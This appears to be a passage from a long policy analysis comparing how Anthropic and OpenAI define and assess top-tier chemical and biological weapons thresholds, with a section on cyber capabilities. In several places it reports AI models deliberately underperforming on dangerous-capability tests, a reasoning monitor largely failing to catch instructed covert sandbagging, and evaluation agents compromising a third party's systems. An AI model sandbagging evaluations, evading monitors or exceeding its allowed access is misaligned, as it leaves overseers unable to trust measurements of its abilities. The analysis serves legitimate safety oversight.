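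The invented model does not cross this threshold, even if it makes the team ten times faster, because the team would still need its specialist. Anthropic's later results for Mythos 5.2 look rather similar, since the model saved people time but showed poor judgement.

Under the new wording, a forecaster predicts that a model will replace a rare kind of scientist. This has little to do with states, because a government that already employs leading specialists could gain a great deal from a model that replaces none of them. Gains of that kind were much of what Amodei described in 2024.

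### Whether the May revision narrowed the test

Anthropic described the change in two ways. In the changelog for version 3.3, it wrote that it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that the arguments it had used to show that past models did not cross the old threshold would also show that they do not cross the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reproduces this passage from the system card in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

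Anthropic's description has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague, and whoever applied it had to decide which kinds of help mattered. The Opus 4.5 card shows that Anthropic was already reading CBRN-4 more strictly than its wording required. If staff had long been asking whether a model could supply missing expertise, version 3.3 may simply have recorded their practice.

But the claim about past arguments is weak support for the two thresholds being equivalent. Those arguments would still work if Anthropic had simply raised the threshold, because every model below the old one would also be below the new one. Anthropic would also have to show that every model below the new threshold would have been below the old one. The invented model is a counterexample whenever its team is working on a sufficiently destructive pathogen.

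*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about an actual model. Opus 4.8 does not meet the new threshold, but that leaves open whether it meets the old one. Anthropic did not prepare a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8, saying that it did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. The review notes that Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological evaluations, results that Anthropic discounted. These results are far from showing that Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold, but they make it less safe to rely on an earlier model's assessment just when the definition has changed.

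In *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, Mowshowitz called the new wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and a weakening of the policy. He thought the change was a revision, as the changelog described it, and that the system card was wrong to call it a clarification. He had learned of the change only from the system card. As he understood it, Opus 4.8 had not crossed the old threshold either, but he wanted Anthropic to say so explicitly if a model ever crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

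He also disagreed with the idea behind the new wording, arguing that the lack of a top virologist is only one of many barriers that together work as a defence in depth against a would-be weapons maker. He presumed that a well-funded state would have a chance of succeeding with only second-tier virologists. He also did not think it obvious that a model had to help with the whole project to be dangerous.

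A hypothetical project that has to get past five independent obstacles, with a 50 per cent chance at each, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. If a model raised each chance to 80 per cent without replacing anyone, the overall chance would rise to about 33 per cent. Mowshowitz worries about this kind of help, which the new threshold would not cover.

Now suppose that one of the five obstacles is the lack of a leading specialist, and that the project has a 1 per cent chance of getting past it without her. Raising the chance of getting past each of the other four from 50 to 80 per cent still leaves the project with less than half a per cent chance of success. If the real world is like this, Anthropic is right to watch for a model that can do the specialist's job and to worry less about help with the other obstacles. Anthropic asserts in the published wording that scarce expertise is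 the primary barrier, but gives no evidence. The threshold as worded also leaves no margin for Anthropic being wrong about this, whereas CBRN-4 covered novel design, speed and lower technical barriers.

"Strictly harder" slightly overstates the change, however. A model that could replace a leading specialist in developing a pathogen about as damaging as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the current threshold but not the one in version 3.0, which required far greater damage. Mowshowitz also described the missing expert as a "Nobel-caliber virologist", a higher standard than one of several hundred leading specialists. Anthropic narrowed the kind of help that counts but lowered the minimum level of harm. The narrowing probably matters more to forecasts than the lower minimum does, because models have so far been better at saving experts time than at replacing them.

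Mowshowitz said he could see why someone might take Anthropic's new position, and objected mainly to how the company had presented it. ConductAtlas noted that Anthropic alone had judged that the old arguments still held, and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree. Anthropic does not appear to have answered these criticisms directly, and it kept the wording when it next revised the policy in July. Its August Risk Report listed the "updated threshold" for novel weapons under changes to the policy, a description closer to the changelog's than to the system card's.

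## What Anthropic's determinations found

Anthropic has judged its models to be below its state-level threshold under all three wordings of that threshold, but with falling confidence. By June 2026 it found it hard to determine whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, and it restricted the model's biological abilities without concluding that the model had done so. The table lists the main determinations.

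| Date | Model or report | Wording in force | Determination | Stated confidence or main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | CBRN-4: uplift to state programmes | Below | "Significantly far away" |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | CBRN-4 | Below | Less clear than Anthropic would like |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 system card | CBRN-4 | Below | Less clear than Anthropic would like |
| February 2026 | Risk Report, on Opus 4.6 | CB-2: help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Below | Limited capabilities; substantial uncertainty |
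| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | CB-2, as in February | Risk still low | Substantial uncertainty |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | CB-2: replacing scarce experts | Below | No advance beyond Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | CB-2, as in May | Below | "Much less clear" than before |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | CB-2, as in May | Below | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | CB-2, as in May | Below | Risk low but not negligible |
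| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | CB-2, as in May | Below | Some uncertainty |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | CB-2, as in May | Below | Poor judgement of novelty and technical detail |

Anthropic could rate the risk as "low" even for a model that had crossed the threshold, because risk also depends on the safeguards and on how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

### February 2026: low risk because of limited capabilities

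In its first Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, citing its models' limited capabilities.

Anthropic had few other safeguards against novel weapons. Its classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, targeted known weapons. Anthropic had not extended them to cover everything that someone developing a novel weapon might ask, and it was unsure whether it should, because blocking so much biology would also hinder beneficial research. The only measure it listed against novel weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

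Opus 4.6 did well on tests with set questions. It scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology, against a baseline of 0.14 for people with PhDs, and 0.615 on a set of hard data-analysis problems, against a human baseline of 0.573. It passed the lower of two marks on all six short computational biology tasks and the upper mark on three. Anthropic called the creative biology test a weak signal because it was unclear what score would correspond to the threshold.

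The model did worse in trials with people. In a virology trial, PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols that contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic's criterion for ruling out the capability was an average of at least 1.8. In another trial, on new biological workflows, some experts found some of the reports concerning, but no report worried all of them.

Specialists also questioned the model over two days to see what help it would give with weapons. They generally agreed that it made research faster and broader, but it did not consistently produce original ideas. It flattered them, invented citations and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

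The trials with people were probably the better evidence, because a single unnoticed error can make a project fail, however much its members know. But the virology trial involved an existing virus, not the novel weapons the threshold covered. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most, so it could only treat its tests as general indications.

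Anthropic had removed some training data to weaken Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities, but it thought a sophisticated actor with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training. States are among the actors most able to steal weights, so the tests may also have understated what the model could do for a state.

In April Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview, but its conclusion about novel weapons hardly changed. Anthropic wrote, again with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, and noted that its policy had not required the restriction.

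### June 2026: near the border

In February, Anthropic thought that its best model could not help well-resourced groups with novel weapons. By 9 June, when it published the system card for Mythos 5, it thought that the new model could probably speed up such work by well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It added that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

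The strongest evidence for a crossing came from a harmless exercise about crop disease. Anthropic gave six teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with someone skilled at working with language models, and all of them used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

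Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic wrote that this suggested the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The CB-2 threshold concerns a team that can manage without a leading specialist, so the exercise tested something close to it.

With only six teams, however, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if the graders had ranked the teams at random. The result is therefore weak evidence that generalists had any advantage, though it counts against a large advantage for specialists. There was also no comparison group working without the model. Specialists might not have done much better than generalists in such a group, in which case Mythos 5 had little difference to remove.

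The graders also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, with an average estimate of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the average implies that the teams worked about 36 times faster. This figure depends on the graders' guesses, because nobody produced the plans without AI. Even a quarter of that gain would matter to a weapons programme that spends much of its time on planning, though it would matter less to one held up by laboratory work, which the exercise did not include.

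Anthropic's other trials gave more mixed results. In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and the participants thought it had compensated for expertise they lacked. But their plans were plausible only in theory, and the model could not solve the remaining practical problems. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up.

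Specialists who tested the model on biology were more impressed. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found it more capable than Mythos Preview. Several reviewers said it gave design help that few people could provide on demand, though only within published knowledge.

A central reason for Anthropic's decision was that it judged Mythos 5 too weak at generating ideas on open-ended problems and at recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise. Leading specialists are valuable partly because they have ideas that are not in the literature and can see why a project is failing. A model that lacks both abilities could still save a team months of reading and planning.

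The decision is reasonable under the May wording, but it depends on how much expertise a model must replace. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might replace an expert in a few areas. That might be enough for a project that needed an expert in only one of them, but Anthropic seems to have asked whether the model could replace such experts in general.

Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold under the earlier wordings. CBRN-4 covered greatly speeding up existing work. The help that Anthropic described in June also seems to meet the February standard of significant help to expert-backed teams. The only open question under that standard is whether the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19.

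Anthropic replaced the February wording two weeks before it published the card, so the outcome for Mythos 5 may well have depended on which wording Anthropic used.

The tests may also have understated the model's abilities. For much of the testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even this version considered refusing a small fraction of biology tasks with harmful or dual uses, or deliberately doing badly on them. Anthropic did not think this had significantly affected its conclusions. Amodei had predicted in 2024 that such behaviour would make testing less reliable at ASL-4, and Mythos 5, which was close to the state-level threshold, showed a mild form of it.

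### August 2026: significant help, but no replacement for experts

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, the company disclosed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

The brokerage Webull reported that Anthropic was now acting as though its models could significantly assist "relevant threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, but that the company did not claim they could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones. By Webull's account, no model had crossed the current CB-2 threshold.

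It is less clear whom Anthropic thought its models could significantly assist. If "relevant threat actors" meant people with basic technical training, the company was repeating its June decision to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. If it meant expert teams, Anthropic was conceding that its models met much of CB-2 as worded in February.

The reported statement seems more likely to refer to the lower tier. Webull described the replacement of experts as "a higher threshold", and in February Anthropic was still highly uncertain whether any of its models met the novice threshold, which would explain the word "now". The statement is therefore not good evidence that a model had crossed the older state-level threshold. The June card is better evidence on that point because it refers to well-resourced actors.

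In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was unconvinced by the case for staying below CB-2. He thought the evidence from Mythos 5 showed a good deal of uplift, and that Anthropic had partly "moved some goalposts" by pointing to weak ideation and strategic judgement. He acknowledged that Anthropic had also taken the danger very seriously in its safeguards.

Mowshowitz also disputed whether poor strategic judgement makes a model safe. Anthropic had argued that this weakness made anyone unlikely to gain much from a single exchange with a model. He replied that a group might already have a strategy and be missing one piece of technical knowledge, which a single answer could supply. This is a good objection for expert teams, which can judge which answers are worth using, but it has less force for a group that needs the model to choose its whole approach.

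Mowshowitz was also not much worried by speed gains as small as the 1.42-fold uplift that Anthropic cited from a study of 2025 models. He said he would worry about a tenfold or greater gain, and above all about people becoming able to do things they otherwise could not. The graders' estimates for the crop-disease exercise were well above tenfold, but they covered only planning.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also estimated that each threat actor had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting to build a novel weapon, and that each attempt had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeded, Anthropic estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that the weapon would be used. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Anthropic's overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which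 is what the same numbers would give for about ten actors.

A model that doubled the chance of a successful attempt would double the total risk. At the upper end, the risk would rise from 2 to 4 per cent per decade, and at the lower end it would still be only 1 in 10,000. The estimated risk can therefore be low despite large uplift, if few actors try and most of them fail. Mowshowitz thought several numbers were too low, especially the chance of an attempt by a large state that expected to succeed. He considered even 2 per cent per decade a very important risk to contain.

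### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and again judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic said it had "improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". Mythos 5 had fallen short because it lacked the necessary original thinking, and this improvement is a step towards it, but better scientific reasoning in general does not prove that a model can invent a weapon.

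The outside reviewers at MCNAIR agreed, based on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. Their main concern was how few people the judgement depended on. They thought some of the exercises might have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three had assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons and whether the results were feasible, so one unusually strict or lenient grader could change the result.

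They also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. The test, which Anthropic had already used for Mythos 5, compared the model with people who worked in machine learning for biology on modelling and designing RNA sequences. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had up to two hours of tool use, access to a graphics processor and up to a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

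A million tokens cost $50, and the reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist would earn $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources than the model. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the token allowance or show how the score changed with it. A state programme would probably spend another $1,000 if that produced a better design.

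The reviewers were also troubled that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess some other dangers, such as those from a model acting on its own. The reviewers suggested that an outside assessor should at least see the unpublished data and be able to question staff, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for a recent Risk Report. They had agreed with Anthropic based only on what it chose to publish, so their review is a check on the company's reasoning more than on its data.

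In the November exercises for Mythos 5.2, a team with expertise in bacteriophages wrote the report with the highest overall score, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. In the June exercise on crop disease, generalists had written the best plans. One top report is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the newer model had made specialists unnecessary.

The estimates of time saved are hard to compare between exercises. The estimate for the Mythos 5.2 work was 15 working days, far less than the 72.5 for the crop-disease plans, which teams made with the older Mythos 5. The newer model was no less useful, but the tasks and graders differed, so the number of days depends as much on the exercise as on the model. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is more informative because Anthropic made it directly.

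Mythos 5.2 still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that had little to do with the problem or overstating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Some teams also had problems with Anthropic's products and tools that were not necessarily the model's fault, so better software might improve the results without a new model.

Specialists had made similar complaints about Opus 4.6 in February. Over those nine months, the models became much faster and more knowledgeable, and Anthropic's reasons for keeping them below CB-2 depended increasingly on one weakness. If a future model overcomes it, the other results would do little to support another rule-out. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around these failings, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would reveal this in advance.

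### Safeguards without a crossing

In June Anthropic added safeguards against the danger that the CB-2 threshold describes, although it had found that Mythos 5 did not cross that threshold. It released the underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with new classifiers that restricted access to advanced biological research. In Anthropic's apps, requests that triggered the classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The company also began a programme to give vetted users access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5.

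*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", a marked change from February, when the company had doubted whether society would gain from such broad restrictions. Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and said that the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate them. Blocking nearly a whole field of science loses a developer customers, so the decision suggests that Anthropic took its uncertainty seriously.

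The blocks also caught a great deal of harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. The company continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, and it kept biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The new safeguards in June were therefore not proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5 card that, where it had the necessary protections, it might go into less detail about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its assessment of risk would depend less on the answer.

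Safeguards can also fail for long periods without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on some conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. Mowshowitz puts the total at 133 million exchanges involving roughly 50,000 people. He reports that the company's main worry was that there might be other mistakes like it.

A state programme that stole the weights of Mythos 5 could run the model without the classifiers, so they may not be its main obstacle. In June Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by theft. It did not believe states were making this a priority. It was still using ASL-3 security, which it had designed to stop non-state attackers, and said it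 was developing stronger protections.

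## What OpenAI and other developers forecast for their top tiers

OpenAI appears never to have said publicly when a model might reach Critical, its top level, in biology and chemistry. It has placed its leading GPT-5 and GPT-6 models at High, the level below, but there is no forecast to compare those determinations with. In cybersecurity, a model reached Critical in September 2026. OpenAI had warned of this 25 days earlier, the day after finding that it could not rule out that level.

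### Critical covers experts and automated laboratories

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is rated Critical in biology and chemistry if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to those in Class A, a US public health category for agents that spread easily and kill many of their victims. The second is that, once connected to tools and equipment, the model can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

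Neither route to Critical mentions states. In the earlier hypothetical, a weapons team does four years' work in two with a model's help. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, the model crosses the threshold whatever kind of weapon the team is making. Under OpenAI's wording, the model doesn't reach Critical by the first route if the team is making a known agent, because the threat has to be novel. Even if the agent is new, it is doubtful that the model "enabled" a project that would have succeeded two years later without it.

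OpenAI's other explanations also suggest that speeding up an existing programme would not be enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, describes Critical capabilities as those that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI also tracks a danger only if the outcome would be "net new", meaning that it could not be brought about at the same scale, by the same actor or at the same cost with tools like those of 2021. An advanced state programme that can already develop new agents would gain little that is net new, except perhaps a lower cost.

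In other ways, Critical is broader than a test of help to states. The expert a model helps can be working alone, with no team or budget. The second route requires no expert, so a model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated agent would be Critical even if its user knew no biology. That ability alone would not cross Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons. A forecast that a model will reach Critical by this route depends partly on progress in laboratory automation, which has little to do with whether a model can replace a leading scientist.

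A forecast that a model will reach Critical in "biology and chemistry" is in practice mostly a forecast about biology. The second route to Critical covers only biological threats, and OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones.

The same revision moved nuclear and radiological risk out of the tracked categories, so these risks have no High or Critical level to forecast. Yet OpenAI's description of the nuclear danger comes closer to covering help to states than its definition of Critical in biology does. It includes a model's ability to "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected, which would most obviously benefit a state with a secret programme.

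### OpenAI dated neither route

OpenAI's undated remark in April 2025 that systems would "soon" pose a meaningful risk of severe harm could describe High as easily as Critical.

Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that models could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or "assist highly skilled actors in creating bioweapons". It forecast that upcoming models would reach High, the level that concerns novices, but did not estimate when a model might help highly skilled actors enough to be Critical.

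Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some models to reach "its highest risk tier", but the warning was about High, the level below Critical. A reader who saw only that summary might later conclude that OpenAI had forecast Critical capability in biology and been wrong.

OpenAI gave no date for reaching Critical in the most natural places for one: the framework's definition, the announcement of the framework, the June 2025 post and the biology section of the GPT-6 Astra system card. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, don't appear to have given one either, though a passing remark in an interview, like Amodei's, would be easy to miss.

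### What OpenAI found in biology

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. The following month, it did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also treats all three models in that family as High.

The determination for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is more informative because OpenAI published results for both levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of its four tests for High. On one of the three, a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra exceeded the 80 per cent threshold only when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63 to 90 per cent. That is a cautious way to decide on safeguards, since a user who gets past the refusals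 may obtain correct answers.

To assess the Critical tier, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new. In each, the model must predict the results of real laboratory experiments, a harmless stand-in for designing something dangerous. The table shows Astra's best result on each test, including results from a version trained without the usual refusals.

| Test for Critical | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
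|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | Measurements of virus–host interactions | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's plasmids | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

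Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It is unclear what OpenAI would have concluded if Astra had passed one or two.

The scores also give little reason to predict that a model will soon cross the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks before Astra, had scored 0.529 on the first test, 0.30 on the second and 0.43 on the third. Only the protein-function score rose much, and some of that gain may be noise, because the version of Astra without refusals scored only 0.35 on that test. If the score rose by another 0.10 with each new model, it would reach the threshold in two more releases, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

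The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set those for the three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that this was difficult. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. It was also retiring two older tests for Critical, on which Astra had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, some earlier versions of the model had worked out a fact about the answers from the name of a setting in the test environment. Astra still scored zero on that test, compared with 7.6 per cent for Sol, but the gap probably reflects the test more than the models' knowledge of biology.

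A larger problem is that the four tests measure only part of what Critical covers. OpenAI believes the obstacles to reaching it include creative ideas and design, but all four tests are about prediction. They also measure what a model can do by itself, whereas the first route to Critical depends on what an expert can do with a model. An expert might get more help from a model that scores 0.45 than from one that scores 0.80. Despite their small samples, Anthropic's exercises came closer to measuring this help because people used the models in them.

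In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, OpenAI added some of what had been missing. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous new ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in ways that lead to creative or novel threats. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its Mythos models.

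The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for an idea to pursue. This is a sensible test of whether the model would give a novice something new, but it is weaker evidence about the first route to Critical, because a real expert could supply the idea and ask the model for help with the rest.

For the second route, the firm Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, in a simulation with harmless organisms. The project would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human steering after the start. Turner reports that OpenAI called this evaluation exploratory and did not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Without that threshold, it would be hard to forecast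 when a model will produce such a result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra had received the same determination.

Outside evidence broadly supports this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". The model scored about 61 per cent on a practical virology test, three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. But it did worse than earlier models on a test of highly specialised biology, which seems closer to what an expert would want help with. Neither test measures whether someone could create a new threat.

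SecureBio also had access to the model before release, including a version without safeguards, and chose its own methods. MCNAIR had wanted this kind of independent check for Mythos 5.1. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate screening programs turned off, refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on one sensitive task. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

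In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw a small net improvement on the tests for Critical and a slight decline on those for High. He doubted that the new models deserved to be called Critical in biology, but wrote, "I am not so confident that they don't." He worried, among other things, that the models might be deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI's experiments give some reason for that worry. When its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities and to hide it, a program that monitored the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases. It caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it held back on the biology tests, but a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low ability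 than a low score from Sol.

### How much warning OpenAI gave in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had run the evaluations "over the past few days" and concluded this "last night", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal.

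OpenAI told the public quickly what it had found, but it had given little notice that such a finding might be coming. The clearest earlier warning was about the High level. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level in cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It had good evidence of a rapid rise, since GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue on the same path.

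That warning came true in February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not seem to have said when a model might reach Critical, the next tier. On 9 July, it wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that its new models did not reach Critical and had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. It added that defenders' current advantage "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve", but did not suggest that this could happen within weeks.

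Four weeks after that card, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. The July determination may still have been correct, since it concerned a less capable model, but this shows that ruling out Critical for one model can be a poor guide to its successor. OpenAI was presumably already developing Astra in July, and a warning then would have been more useful than one in August.

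OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at Critical. It released Astra two days later. The August statement was a correct next-model warning, made 25 days before the determination and 27 days before release. But it reported test results that OpenAI already had, so it is better evidence of candour than of forecasting ability.

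The short notice led OpenAI to pause activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Separately, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

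If OpenAI had forecast Critical six months ahead, it could have built more of these protections before it needed them. It may have made such a forecast privately, but outsiders who had to prepare, such as operators of systems that Astra might be able to attack, could use only what OpenAI published.

The results so far don't suggest that biology will follow the same pattern, though it could. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, cyber capability rose from High to Critical while scores on biological design hardly moved. OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months in cybersecurity, but in biology it had made no Critical determination as of GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 months after its first High model. General progress in AI does not raise every dangerous capability at the same speed, which is also a problem for forecasts like Amodei's that rely on scaling laws.

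The evidence also differs between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could let Astra attempt something very close to what the threshold describes. Within days or weeks of testing, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In biology, no responsible developer would ask a model to demonstrate Critical capability by creating a new pathogen, so the evidence will remain indirect. The first sign that a model has crossed the threshold is likely to be another statement that OpenAI cannot rule it out, perhaps followed by a much longer period of doubt.

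### Other developers' thresholds describe different events

Forecasts from other companies would be hard to combine with those of Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies' thresholds differ in who receives the help. Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon each published a framework in February 2025. Meta's was the closest match to the top tiers because it included a biological weapons outcome involving highly skilled actors. Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons concerned help to actors with few resources, and Amazon's concerned help to people who are not experts in the subject, so both are nearer to the novice tier.

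A prediction that "frontier models" will reach the top weapons threshold by some year could thus be true for one company and false for another, even if their models were equally capable. Testing Amodei's range for ASL-4 against a Google or Amazon determination also requires first deciding whether those companies were looking for the same thing.

### What OpenAI's silence leaves unknown

OpenAI has not forecast when a model will reach Critical in biology, so no one could show that its expectations were wrong, whether a model reaches that level in 2027 or none has by 2035. Amodei's forecast could prove wrong after the end of 2028. Counting only errors would therefore make OpenAI look better than Anthropic because OpenAI said less.

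OpenAI may have had good reasons not to give a date. It replaced most of its tests for Critical in September 2026, and two months later it had no threshold for its new test of laboratory automation. The definition of Critical may also change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Any date it gave might have been little more than a guess. But Amodei was also guessing, and listeners at least learned that he considered 2025 possible.

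OpenAI developed three new tests for Critical, which suggests that it thought the level was close enough to be worth measuring better. But in April 2025 it had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, which might suggest that it thought the level was still some way off. Either fact could equally reflect how much staff time was available, so neither is a good substitute for a stated date.

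OpenAI could make a useful forecast without knowing exactly where Critical begins. Before testing its next model, it could publish the probability that the model will pass each of the four thresholds it used for Astra. The results would be known within months, and after several releases outsiders could check whether events OpenAI gave a 20 per cent chance happened about one time in five.

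## Forecasts for the novice tier, which came due first

Amodei's range for ASL-4 runs to the end of 2028, but his and Anthropic's forecasts of when the company would need ASL-3, the safeguards for the novice tier, have come due. So have OpenAI's forecasts for High, its own novice tier. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology on 17 July 2025.

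Both companies had warned of this between 29 and 405 days ahead, but both acted as a precaution, without finding that a model had crossed the threshold. The forecasts were right about what the companies would do, but it is harder to say whether they were right about what the models could do.

### Anthropic's forecasts of ASL-3

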